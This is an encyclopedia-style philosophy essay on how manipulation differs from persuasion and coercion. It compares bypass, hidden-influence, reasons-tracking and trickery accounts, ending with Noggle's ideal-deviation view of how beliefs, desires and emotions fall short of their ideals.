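# Trickery and ideal-deviation accounts of manipulation

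## What is manipulation, and what must an account of it explain?

Manipulation, in the sense that matters to ethics, is a way of getting another person to think, feel or do something. People usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which uses threats or force. They also usually mean the word as a criticism, though they may struggle to say exactly what the manipulator did wrong. One family of philosophical theories treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar leads a person into a false belief. On a trickery account, a manipulator similarly leads a person into a fault, which may be a false belief, an irrational desire, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention to the wrong things.

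Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for the psychological control of other people to 1828, but the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s. Few others appeared until the 2000s, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on nudges (changes in the presentation of a choice that steer people without removing options) increased interest in the subject. In 2025 Shlomo Cohen and Robert Noggle each published a book-length theory, and they disagree even about whether manipulation can be defined. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with one issue scheduled for September 2026 and a second, of comments by other philosophers, for March 2027.

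### Irving and Tonya

Suppose that Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has given her reasons, but they have not changed her mind, and he is unwilling to threaten or force her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next. Irving is the influencer, the person who tries to change what another person thinks, feels or does, and Tonya is his target.

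He might exaggerate the advantages of X and play down those of Y. He might make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, which most people would call a guilt trip. He might nag her until she gives in. He might make her doubt her own judgment so that she comes to rely on his, which is gaslighting. Or he might make it clear that he will sulk, turn unpleasant or end the friendship if she does Y, which is emotional blackmail. He might also use charm or peer pressure, or stoke a fear Tonya already has.

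These tactics work in different ways. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture of her options. Nagging may not, because she may know exactly what Irving wants and why he keeps asking, and do X to make him stop. Gaslighting damages her trust in her own judgment, while emotional blackmail can leave that trust intact and make choosing Y worse for her. An account of manipulation must explain why all of these tactics count as manipulation, or give a good reason to exclude some. Noggle grants that not everyone will count every tactic as manipulation, and that a well-supported theory might change some verdicts. The details of a case also matter. If Y is seriously immoral, Tonya may be right to feel guilty about preferring it, and then Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel that way.

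### Neighbouring kinds of influence

*Manipulation*, an encyclopedia article (Todd 2013), uses two cases to mark the usual boundaries of manipulation. Cody tells Valerie to hand over her money or die. Rick, a charity worker, asks Valerie for money and points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both want her money, but Cody is coercing her and Rick is trying to persuade her rationally, and neither is manipulating her.

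In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein understands coercion as the threat or use of force, though he would extend the term to an employer who tells a worker to come in on Saturdays or lose the job. Coercion leaves a person some alternatives, since someone facing a legal penalty can still pay the fine, go to jail or run. It doesn't normally involve fooling anyone, because a threat works only if the target understands it, so the coercer has good reason to be clear.

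Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, argue against defining manipulation as whatever lies between coercion and persuasion. Philosophers do not understand coercion and persuasion well enough to define a third thing by excluding them, and even if they did, knowing that manipulation is not coercion would tell us little about what it is. The demarcation problem, as Jongepier and Klenk call it, is to find a feature or set of features that manipulation has and neighbouring forms of influence lack.

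Manipulation is closely related to deception, but Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that it need not involve deceit. He suspects that philosophers neglected manipulation partly because they assumed it always did, in which case a theory of deception would have covered it. His counterexample is an adult who sulks when he does not get his way. His friend already knows that he is upset, so the friend forms no new belief, true or false, from the sulking, but gives in anyway.

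In the debate about free will, the word "manipulation" refers to something much more drastic. Todd describes neuroscientists who have secretly put a chip in the brain of a man called Jones and can induce desires in him by remote control. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held, roughly, that people act freely when they act on desires that they want to have. The neuroscientists make Jones want to rob a store and also make him want to have that desire, so he meets Frankfurt's condition when he robs it. If Jones is still not responsible for the robbery, then the condition is not enough for freedom. Some philosophers go further and argue that in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, everyone is in much the same position as Jones.

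Noggle calls this wholesale programming of a mind global manipulation, and distinguishes it from the ordinary manipulation of daily life. Irving leaves most of Tonya's mind unchanged. She still compares X with Y and makes a choice, and few philosophers have asked whether his tactics make her slightly less free or less responsible for that choice. People could also reasonably complain that Irving is manipulative. Todd notes that it would be odd to make this complaint about the neuroscientists, even though they are certainly manipulating Jones, just as it would be odd to make it about an engineer operating a machine.

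### Changing a mind and arranging a situation

There is a further division within ordinary manipulation. Joel Rudinow, who published one of the first philosophical papers on the subject in 1978, imagined a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. The man pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police ask her to. She admits him against her wishes, though she has no false belief about him.

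The malingerer gets his way with the officer by changing the officer's mind. He gets his way with the psychiatrist without changing her mind, by arranging her situation so that the rules lead her to do what he wants. In his 1996 paper, Noggle hesitates to call the second case manipulation and suggests "maneuvering" instead. He compares maneuvering to herding cattle and manipulation proper to riding a horse. Others do call the second case manipulation. The political scientist William Riker wrote a book on political manipulation of this kind, with gerrymandering and strategic voting among its examples.

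Trickery accounts and the rival accounts in the following sections are theories of what happens in the police officer case. The distinction between that case and the psychiatrist case is not perfectly sharp, however. When Irving threatens to end the friendship, he changes Tonya's situation, because she can no longer do Y and keep him as a friend. By that test, emotional blackmail belongs with the psychiatrist case. But as Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to interfere with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's in *Othello* when he plants a handkerchief where it will make him jealous, and Iago's trick is a very clear case of manipulation. Theories of the police officer case therefore still have to deal with emotional blackmail.

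### Two questions

Noggle distinguishes two questions about manipulation: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Suppose Tonya, a terrorist in custody, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, has to find it before it goes off. If he gets the location out of her by playing on her guilt or her fears, many people would say that he manipulated her and that he was right to do so. Their first judgment answers the identification question, and their second answers the evaluation question.

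Some philosophers doubt that defining manipulation can be separated so neatly from judging it. They think "manipulative" may be like "cruel", a word that both describes an act and condemns it. Sunstein disagrees, and defines manipulation before judging it. He gives the example of a person who manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health. Jongepier and Klenk report a further argument from the philosopher Allen Wood. When somebody asks what is wrong with social media, "it is manipulative" sounds like an informative reply. If the word simply meant a bad kind of influence, the reply would explain much less than it seems to.

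This is a good reason to keep wrongness out of the definition, but the definition still limits what we can say about wrongness. Suppose we adopt the crude definition that all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation, and also claim that manipulation is always wrong. Then rational persuasion is the only permissible way to influence people without coercing them. Hardly anyone would accept that, so we must reject at least one of the two claims. A definition can also suggest why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. If manipulation is closely related to deception, for example, it is plausibly wrong for the same reasons.

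### How philosophers test a definition

Most work on the identification question uses what Jongepier and Klenk call the method of cases. A philosopher proposes conditions that are supposed to be necessary (every case of manipulation meets them) and jointly sufficient (everything that meets them is manipulation). Then the philosopher, or more often a critic, describes a case and checks whether the definition classifies it as people would without the definition. A definition is too broad if it includes cases that are not manipulation, and too narrow if it excludes cases that are. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) likewise aims to find something that all forms of manipulation share and that other kinds of influence lack.

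The crude definition is too broad. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service and dressing well for a job interview. Neither involves coercion or argument, yet normally nobody would call either one manipulative. Defining manipulation as influence by deception is too narrow, since it leaves out the sulking friend and most nagging.

Defining manipulation as deception may also be too broad. Rudinow describes a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. The man deceives them, but Rudinow does not think he manipulates them, because he exploits a goal they already have and does not try to change it. In Todd's version, the man says an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so the travellers decide to go to Minsk instead. This deception changes their goal, but Todd still expects them to feel duped rather than manipulated.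 Todd guesses that the trick is too simple, since it relies on people's general trust in what strangers tell them and not on any special knowledge of these travellers.

But Noggle's 1996 account counts every lie as manipulation, and he thinks this is intuitively correct. Competent philosophers can evidently reach opposite verdicts on much the same case, which is a weakness in the method. Jongepier and Klenk press the general worry that the intuitions are largely those of philosophers in rich Western countries, and that surveys of other people might not settle matters if "manipulation" proves to be a partly technical term. The concept may also have vague boundaries, and its cases might be united by their resemblance to a few clear examples rather than by a feature they all share. Cohen, who is sceptical of definitions, does not treat a counterexample as a refutation, because some vagueness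 is to be expected in any account of social life.

Cases are still useful, but a theory's failure on a central case, such as Iago's treatment of Othello, should count for much more than an odd verdict about the road to Minsk. Readers who do not share Noggle's intuitions about the word "manipulation" can instead read him as recommending a way to use it, and judge the recommendation by whether it brings out moral features of these acts that were easy to miss before.

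### Three families of account

Most theories of manipulation belong to one of three families, though some could sit in more than one.

According to the bypass account, manipulation bypasses the target's rational deliberation. In the best-known version, the hidden-influence account, manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state or a bad reason. Deception is the special case in which the fault is a false belief. In Noggle's 1996 version, the ideal-deviation account, the fault is a deviation from the ideals that govern beliefs, desires and emotions.

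On the pressure account, some or all manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. The influencer penalizes refusal or makes it uncomfortable, as Irving does when he nags or threatens to sulk. Some philosophers combine this account with the trickery account, holding that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure.

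## Does manipulation work by bypassing reason?

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. He rejects this view and suspects that some of its appeal comes from a quick argument. Rational persuasion is harmless or even admirable, and it works by engaging a person's reason. Manipulation is bad, so it must work in some other way. This argument fails if a manipulator can use a good method for a bad purpose. Some cases do support the view, however. If a message too brief to notice could make cinemagoers buy a Coke, almost everyone would call that manipulation, and the obvious explanation is that the message gave them nothing to think about.

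Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who say manipulation bypasses reason do not always mean it as a definition. The claim is hard to dispute as a loose description of typical manipulators, but whether it also works as a definition depends on what "bypass" means.

### Influence with no input from deliberation

On a literal reading of the bypass account, a manipulator produces behaviour without any contribution from the target's deliberation. Subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning fit this description as most people imagine them. Noggle thinks popular accounts wildly exaggerate the power of these techniques, but they would be clear cases of manipulation if they worked as advertised. Gorin takes another example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants Beth, an academic in one of his departments, to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash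 her. Without involving her own reasoning, they replace the values that were holding her back with those that make a productive scholar.

The philosopher Eric Cave applied the idea to more ordinary situations. He distinguished a person's concerns, the things she consciously favours, from motives she is not conscious of, and defined "motive manipulation" as influence that works through the unconscious motives. In his example, a friend has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with you. Halfway to the theatre, the friend triggers your unconscious compulsion to check the stove. You turn back, and you both miss the opening.

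This reading contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion as sharply as possible, but it excludes all ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya. If he exaggerates the advantages of X, he needs her to compare X with Y and draw a conclusion. If he makes her feel guilty, the guilt becomes one of the things she weighs. A definition that covers brainwashing and hypnosis but excludes guilt trips does not define manipulation. Even the stove case may not fit. Gorin treats it as interference with reason rather than a bypass, because you had decided to go to the play and the compulsion stopped you from acting on your decision. Cave did not claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives.

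### Influence the target does not notice

A more promising idea is that manipulation bypasses conscious reasoning by escaping the target's attention. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that manipulation is covert, in that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler later proposed that someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it, though Strudler did not think this covered every case of manipulation.

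The best-known version comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They require the influencer to act intentionally and to exploit weak points in how the target decides, and the target to be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily. One way to do this is to lie, as when a person who wants the house cleaned falsely tells a partner that the partner's mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also tempt, flatter or frighten the target without planting any false belief, as long as the target does not notice the strategy while it is in use.

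This hidden-influence account does much better with everyday cases. It covers gaslighting, misdirection, most deception, and the exploitation of mental shortcuts that people do not know they are using. It also explains why manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. Persuaders and robbers are open about what they want, whereas the targets of manipulation usually find out afterwards, if at all, and then feel played. Susser and colleagues also explain the harm. Everyone is subject to countless influences, but people can take account of the ones they see when deciding what to do. They cannot do this with a hidden influence, which therefore threatens their autonomy, their capacity to run their own lives.

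Klenk and Hancock (2019) disputed that last step in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They replied that a person can be fully autonomous while someone is manipulating her, and that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, the hidden-influence account explains less of why manipulation is bad, though it could still define manipulation correctly.

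Michael Klenk, one of the two, has since given what may be the best theoretical argument for the account, although he rejects it. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), he asks what happens if a manipulator's influence is in plain view. If the target goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence, and if she does not, it looks like coercion. It then becomes hard to treat manipulation as a separate category. Secrecy would solve this problem, because a person who cannot see an influence may go along willingly and still have a complaint.

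But people sometimes do a thing freely while believing that they shouldn't. Klenk himself borrows a case of this kind from Gorin. Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, is competing with Adams for a promotion. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers him drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and is open about wanting him to relapse. After a particularly stressful event, Wilson gives in, starts missing work and loses the promotion. Adams has not coerced him, but it would be strange to find nothing wrong with what Adams did. It is natural to call it manipulation, even though Adams hid none of it.

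Guilt trips can be just as open. Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that Janice might know perfectly well why Mike is doing this, and that he might even admit it, but that the guilt could still influence her. Nagging and peer pressure are even harder to hide. For example, a teenager can hardly nag for a new phone without the parent noticing.

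Some of Klenk's counterexamples are weaker. In one, taken from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise to treat Black American defectors well. The Black soldiers know that the promise is false and that it is meant to sow distrust. The plan works anyway, because their white comrades can no longer be sure that nobody will defect, and the Americans withdraw the Black units. Klenk counts this as manipulation without anything hidden. But the propagandists rely on white soldiers not knowing how much the Black soldiers know, so a defender of the hidden-influence account could reasonably say that something is hidden.

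Susser and colleagues anticipated the objection about open guilt and temptation. They suspect that an influencer in such cases is usually trying to hide his strategy and failing. People may call him manipulative because he keeps attempting to manipulate, but in their view he succeeds only when the target is unaware of what he is doing. This is probably true of some clumsy guilt trips, but not of Mike or Adams, who don't try to hide anything. It also implies that Adams tried and failed to manipulate Wilson, which is odd because Adams got everything he wanted.

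Klenk also has an objection that does not depend on these cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether it occurs depends on whether the target notices. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a customer a more expensive model by playing on her pride, and she sees through it. On the hidden-influence account, there was no manipulation. Klenk thinks this makes the answer depend on the wrong person, since what makes an act manipulative is presumably what the manipulator does. The account also suggests that targets who could have noticed are partly at fault, and it may encourage governments to educate the public when they should be regulating those who influence it.

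This is less damaging than it looks. "Deceive" works the same way. If I tell you a lie and you don't believe it, I have lied to you but haven't deceived you, and nobody concludes from this that the gullible are to blame for being deceived. A defender of the hidden-influence account can say that the salesman acted manipulatively but failed to manipulate the customer. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction between the act and its success, but he denies that it rescues the account, because he takes the account to be about the act. The cases of open manipulation are a bigger problem for the account.

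### Hiding the intention

Perhaps a manipulator can influence someone openly as long as the intention behind the influence stays hidden. Someone who knows that you are trying to influence her may still let down her guard if she is wrong about why. Radim Belohrad, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield proposes a related definition in *On the concept of political manipulation*: manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them.

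Iago fits this description well. Othello knows that Iago is advising him, and the advice works because Othello thinks it comes from a friend. Exaggeration also works better when the listener believes that the speaker is trying to be objective. But the parent knows that the teenager wants a phone. When adolescents press a friend to smoke, the friend knows what they want. Mike tells Janice that he wants her to stay at home.

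Whitfield's definition is a little more flexible, because it requires only that the influencer could plausibly deny the intention. Noggle doubts that this is flexible enough, and he seems right. Suppose the teenager announces that he will keep nagging until he gets the phone. He can no longer plausibly deny his intention, but he is still nagging, and his parents may give in sooner.

These proposals have also moved far from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. If what matters is that Othello is wrong about Iago's intentions, then Iago has led him into a false belief, as a trickery account would say. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that their view is close to the trickery account and present it as a more concrete version. Klenk goes further and argues that hidden influence always involves deception, broadly understood, because it leaves the target with a false view of the influencer's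 aims or methods, or with no view at all. The last part is a stretch, because a shopper who has never thought about the music in a supermarket has no false belief about it.

### Non-rational influence on deliberation

Joseph Raz suggested a different contrast with coercion. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One way to develop this is to say that manipulation introduces non-rational influences into deliberation. The target still deliberates, and may know exactly what the manipulator is doing, but something other than good reasons affects the result.

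This version can explain cases of open manipulation. Mike's guilt trip works through Janice's guilt whether or not she sees what he is doing, and Adams relies on a craving that Wilson is fully aware of. The version also preserves the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion without appealing to hypnosis or brain surgery.

A problem for this view is that much innocent influence is non-rational. A cigarette packet with a photograph of a diseased lung may tell smokers nothing new and work by frightening or disgusting them. Few people think the health ministry is manipulating smokers, or at least it isn't obvious that it is. Much moral persuasion works similarly. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being bullied is inviting him to feel something, and the feeling may influence him more than any argument. Even dressing up for a date is an attempt at non-rational influence, since one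 evening's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is usually like.

A defender could accept that all of this is manipulation and add that manipulation is often harmless. But as Noggle says, this only moves the problem. We would still want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the kind people complain about, and the definition would not help.

Sunstein's recent definition runs into a similar difficulty. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This plausible definition depends heavily on what counts as respect. The photograph on the packet does not engage reflection very much, but two people who disagreed about whether it is manipulative would be arguing over whether it fails to respect smokers. Klenk made this kind of complaint about an earlier version, in which the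 manipulator does not "sufficiently" engage the target's reflection. He thought Sunstein was relying on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. If so, it is awkward for Sunstein, who wants to define manipulation before judging it.

### A dilemma about breadth

These difficulties are connected. Noggle sets them out as a series of moves, each of which fixes the previous problem and creates another.

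1. Suppose that to bypass reason is to produce behaviour with no input from deliberation. Then guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging are not manipulation, and the definition is much too narrow.
2. Loosen it, so that any non-rational influence on deliberation counts as bypassing reason. Now the definition includes these tactics, but it also includes graphic warnings and appeals to sympathy, so it is too broad.
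3. Keep the looser definition, but say that emotions can be part of reason. Fear of cancer is a sensible response to cigarettes, so a warning that arouses it need not bypass anything. This removes the absurd result that every emotional appeal is manipulative. It leaves open which ones are.

There are good independent reasons for taking the third step. Someone who felt no fear in front of a charging bull would not be more rational for it. But in another of Gorin's cases, some officials want to pass a law that will increase their power and enrich their patrons. They use a compliant press to frighten the public, then present the law as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. The officials and the health ministry both work through fear. If fear always bypasses reason, both are manipulating people, and if it never does, neither is. To reach the natural verdict that only the officials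 are, we have to say that the smokers' fear is appropriate in a way that the public's fear of its enemies is not, perhaps because the danger is smaller than people have come to believe, or because the law would do little about it. But then the cases differ in whether the emotion is a good response to the facts, and the word "bypass" adds nothing to that explanation.

Appealing to secrecy doesn't provide a workable definition between the narrow and broad ones either. It would help with the case of officials who conceal their purpose, but not with that of Mike, who tells Janice exactly how he feels and what he wants.

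### The candidate who quotes Scripture

In all the cases so far, the manipulator might get his way because his target reasons badly or not at all. Gorin's Election case is meant to show that a manipulator may need his target to reason well. Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he regularly quotes the Bible while arguing for his policies. Some religious voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him.

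Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters, but Jones has not bypassed their reason. He wants them to treat his quotations as evidence of his character, combine it with their values, and conclude that they should support him. If he had thought they couldn't reason this way, he would have had no reason to quote Scripture to them. The voters also make no obvious logical mistake, because a candidate who keeps quoting the Bible in public usually does believe in it.

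Gorin's case refutes the claim that deliberation plays no part in manipulation. It does not refute the hidden-influence account, since the voters don't know about Jones's scepticism and could not easily discover it. A trickery account explains the case at least as simply, because Jones gets the voters to believe falsely that he shares their faith. The case also shows that reasoning well does not protect people from manipulation, since someone who reasons well from false premises will reliably reach the conclusion the manipulator has chosen.

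### Making a target respond badly to reasons

The idea that manipulation works against reason is partly right, and several philosophers have tried to keep it without the word "bypass". Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin later proposed, in 2018, that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo wrote in 2025 that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action. As a result, the target fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

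Hanna's phrase "for the worse" is an improvement. A frightening photograph that helps a smoker appreciate the danger improves the smoker's deliberation, so it is not manipulative, whereas the officials' campaign is. Raz's word "perverts" may already have implied this distinction. The Election case is harder for Hanna, since Jones supplies what looks like ordinary evidence and it is not clear that his means are non-rational. The case fits Renzo's view well. He holds that manipulation uses the target's rational faculties rather than bypassing them, and Jones turns the voters' own efforts to choose a suitable candidate against them.

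Renzo's clause about acting for the wrong reason is also useful. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to choose the treatment she would choose when well. Her doctor gets her to choose it by exploiting the framing effect, the tendency to decide differently when someone words the same facts differently. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, though he doesn't think it wrong. If she decides better than she would have alone, Hanna's definition seems to leave the doctor out. Renzo's definition can include the doctor because the patient does what she has reason to do, but does it because of the wording.

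All three proposals are close to the trickery account. Someone with a false belief or an exaggerated fear will usually respond badly to her reasons, so most trickery will interfere with reasons in the way that Hanna and Renzo describe. Noggle has suggested that his recent theory could be stated in terms of tracking reasons. The two approaches would classify some cases differently if an influencer can make someone respond badly to reasons without giving her any particular faulty attitude. For example, a negotiator might keep the other side talking until four in the morning and then produce the contract. The other side has no false belief about the contract but is too tired to see what is wrong with one of its clauses. If this is manipulation, it is easier to explain as interference with reasons than as trickery.

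The main difficulty for these accounts is that "reasons" can mean several things. In an example from Gorin's 2014 paper, Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. If a person's reasons depend on his own beliefs and values, James did not interfere with Jacques's response to his reasons, because Jacques did what followed from his beliefs and values. But if some reasons hold whatever a person thinks, Jacques probably had excellent reasons to stay alive, and James exploited his failure to see them.

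The choice also matters in less dramatic cases. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is arguing with Bob and gives him only accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true. She withholds other facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna may have helped Bob respond well to reasons if that means ending up with a true and well-supported belief, but she has hindered him if it means weighing the relevant evidence for himself. When Irving the interrogator plays on Tonya's guilt to find the bomb, he brings her closer to doing what she has moral reason to do, though perhaps further from what is in her interest.

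Those who think manipulation bypasses reason must also specify how well people have to respond to reasons. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea complain that many philosophical accounts of manipulation leave out how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. If the standard is perfect rationality, almost everyone fails it on almost any day, including the smoker who quits because of a photograph. But if people are held only to how they normally decide, an influencer who exploits a common bias may leave his target deciding no worse than usual. Noggle concludes that we cannot properly assess these accounts until their defenders say which reasons they mean. Defenders of trickery accounts must also specify a standard, but they can set separate ones for beliefs, for fear or guilt, and for desires.

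## What does it mean for beliefs, desires and emotions to fall short of their ideals?

Noggle proposed standards of this kind in 1996. He began with eight cases that seemed to him manipulative, including a bank swindle, a temptation and a sulk, and looked for something they shared. He noticed that in many of them the manipulator leads someone astray, so he had to explain what the person is led away from. His answer was certain ideals that people try to meet in what they believe, want and feel.

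According to Noggle, a person acts manipulatively if he tries to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the ideals that govern them. Noggle compares this to operating a machine. Belief, desire and emotion are the three main "psychological levers", each with an ideal setting, and a manipulator tries to move at least one of them away from that setting. Hardly anyone fully meets these ideals, so Noggle adds in a note that, strictly speaking, the manipulator tries to make the target fall further short than she already does.

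This definition, like the definition of lying, is about what someone attempts. The car salesman therefore acted manipulatively even though his customer saw through him, and nobody can act manipulatively by accident. Noggle also judges the attempt by the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the target.

The manipulator need not want anything further from the target. Dunstan's doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which develops Noggle's account, gives the example of a prisoner who lies to his guards about where fights have broken out. He wants no favours from them and simply enjoys having power over people who have power over him. He still seems to be manipulating them.

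### Beliefs

The first ideal for beliefs is truth. In the bank case, a swindler claims to be a police officer who is trying to catch a dishonest teller. He asks his victim to withdraw her life savings, and then disappears with the money. The swindler uses the lever of belief, and the deviation is her false belief that she is helping the police. Her desires and emotions may still meet their ideals. If he were a police officer, it would make sense for her to want to help and to feel indignant about the teller.

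People can also mislead each other with truths, so Noggle adds an ideal for attention. Ideally, a person attends to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. The "only if" rules out distracting someone with red herrings, which may be true but are irrelevant to the decision, or flooding her with trivia until she cannot concentrate on what matters. The "if" rules out omitting relevant facts. One of the eight cases is a charity that collects for a good cause but does not mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for its managers. The donors may believe nothing false about the cause, but they decide whether to give without an obviously relevant fact.

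Dunstan prefers to treat truth and relevance as two separate ideals. A false belief is a fault in any situation, whereas relevance depends on the situation. Knowing how many planets there are is fine, but the number should not influence a decision about what to have for dinner.

Iago's insinuations show how a manipulator can use attention to produce a false belief. He wants Othello to think that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with his lieutenant, Cassio. Iago first hints at the affair. Once Othello is suspicious, he treats things as evidence that he would normally have ignored, such as a lost handkerchief that turns up in Cashio's possession. Iago then draws Othello's attention to whichever of his beliefs support the suspicion, although Iago knows that those beliefs are false. Noggle says that Iago does this without lying outright. Iago does tell some plain lies in the play, but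 his insinuations would be manipulative without them. The manipulation again works through belief, because Iago tries to make Othello violate the ideal of attending to what is true and relevant.

### Desires

For Noggle, a person's desires should ideally conform to her own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. He calls desires that don't "subjectively irrational." One form of this irrationality is akrasia, which is acting, or being most strongly moved to act, against one's own judgment. A woman may believe she should go to the dentist but have no desire to go. More often, a person has some desire to do what she thinks best but is tempted by a stronger desire to do something else.

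Satan's temptation of Christ is the clearest case. While Christ is fasting in the wilderness, Satan reminds him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both statements are true, and Christ presumably knew them already. Satan wants Christ's desire for food to become stronger than his desire to continue the fast, while Christ still judges that he should continue. The lever is desire, the ideal is that desires agree with judgment, and the intended deviation is akrasia. Christ refuses to break the fast, but Satan has still acted manipulatively because he tried to cause this deviation.

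Adams successfully did the same thing to Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, and on this account it doesn't matter that he did it openly. Dunstan adds that a manipulator can also weaken a desire. A flatmate who groans every time you pick up your running shoes may be trying to make your desire to run weaker than you think it should be.

This ideal compares people's desires with their own judgment, however foolish that judgment is. Suppose a man has read that eating nothing for three weeks will purify his blood, and his sister cooks his favourite dinner, hoping the smell will break his resolve. By this standard she is tempting him just as Satan tempted Christ. This result isn't absurd, because he might be glad of the meal and still complain that she appealed to his appetite when she could have argued with him about the diet. Some people will still think it is the wrong result, since she is trying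 to save him from a dangerous mistake.

Conditioning is another way to produce a desire that does not match a person's judgment. According to a well-known story, the students of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist famous for shaping animals' behaviour with rewards, agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step toward the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, and if this really was conditioning (a caveat Noggle himself makes), the students made Skinner want to move toward the door without giving him any belief that he had a reason to. If Skinner had instead concluded that his lecture was easier to follow from the doorway, his desire would have matched his judgment, and the fault would have been in his beliefs.

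The philosopher Patricia Greenspan discusses a similar story, in which a psychology class conditions its professor to leave his favourite corner of the room, but she explains it differently. She thinks he is not exactly deceived, although he fails to notice that his students are plotting. He stands where he can connect with the class, as any lecturer would. There is also something like a threat, because he will lose their attention if he goes back to his corner.

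If Greenspan is right, the professor has a good reason to move, since the students listen only when he does, but he lacks a relevant fact about why they are listening. That makes the case a little like the charity scam and the case of the psychiatrist whose situation the malingerer rearranged. The ideal-deviation account can still classify it as manipulation, but the deviation would then be in what the professor attends to, not in his desires. The anecdote has too little detail to show which explanation is right.

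### Emotions

Each emotion is appropriate under its own conditions. Fear is appropriate to danger, and jealousy to a lover's affair with someone else. As a rough general rule, Noggle suggests that positive emotions such as joy and hope are appropriate when a person wants something to be the case and believes that it is, or probably is. Negative emotions such as anger and fear are appropriate when she wants something to be the case and believes that it isn't, or probably isn't. The belief should also be true. If I am happy because I think I have won a prize but I haven't, my happiness falls short of the ideal.

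Dunstan identifies this idea of appropriateness with what other philosophers call fittingness. A fitting emotion suits its object but may be open to criticism on other grounds. For example, a sexist joke can be funny, which makes amusement fitting, even if there are moral reasons not to be amused.

Iago manipulates Othello through his emotions, playing on his jealousy and anger until he murders Desdemona. Ideally, jealousy fits the facts, but Othello's doesn't, because Desdemona has been faithful. His murderous rage would also have been out of all proportion even if she had been unfaithful.

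Dunstan says that the ideal of fittingness is, in practice, much the same as the ideal of truth. If so, the third lever may be unnecessary, because giving someone an unfitting emotion would amount to giving them a false belief. Noggle has an example meant to separate the two ideals. Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. It would be appropriate for Peter to feel sad, but Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Peter need not be wrong about what happened. Still, one could reply that anger includes the thought that Mary has done something wrong, in which case Paul is trying to give Peter a false belief.

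A better reason to keep emotion as the third lever is that emotions can persist even when a person knows they are unwarranted. Some people are terrified of spiders they know are harmless. Someone who puts a house spider on such a person's pillow to get her out of the room relies on her fear, not on a false belief about spiders. A theory that mentioned only beliefs would miss this case.

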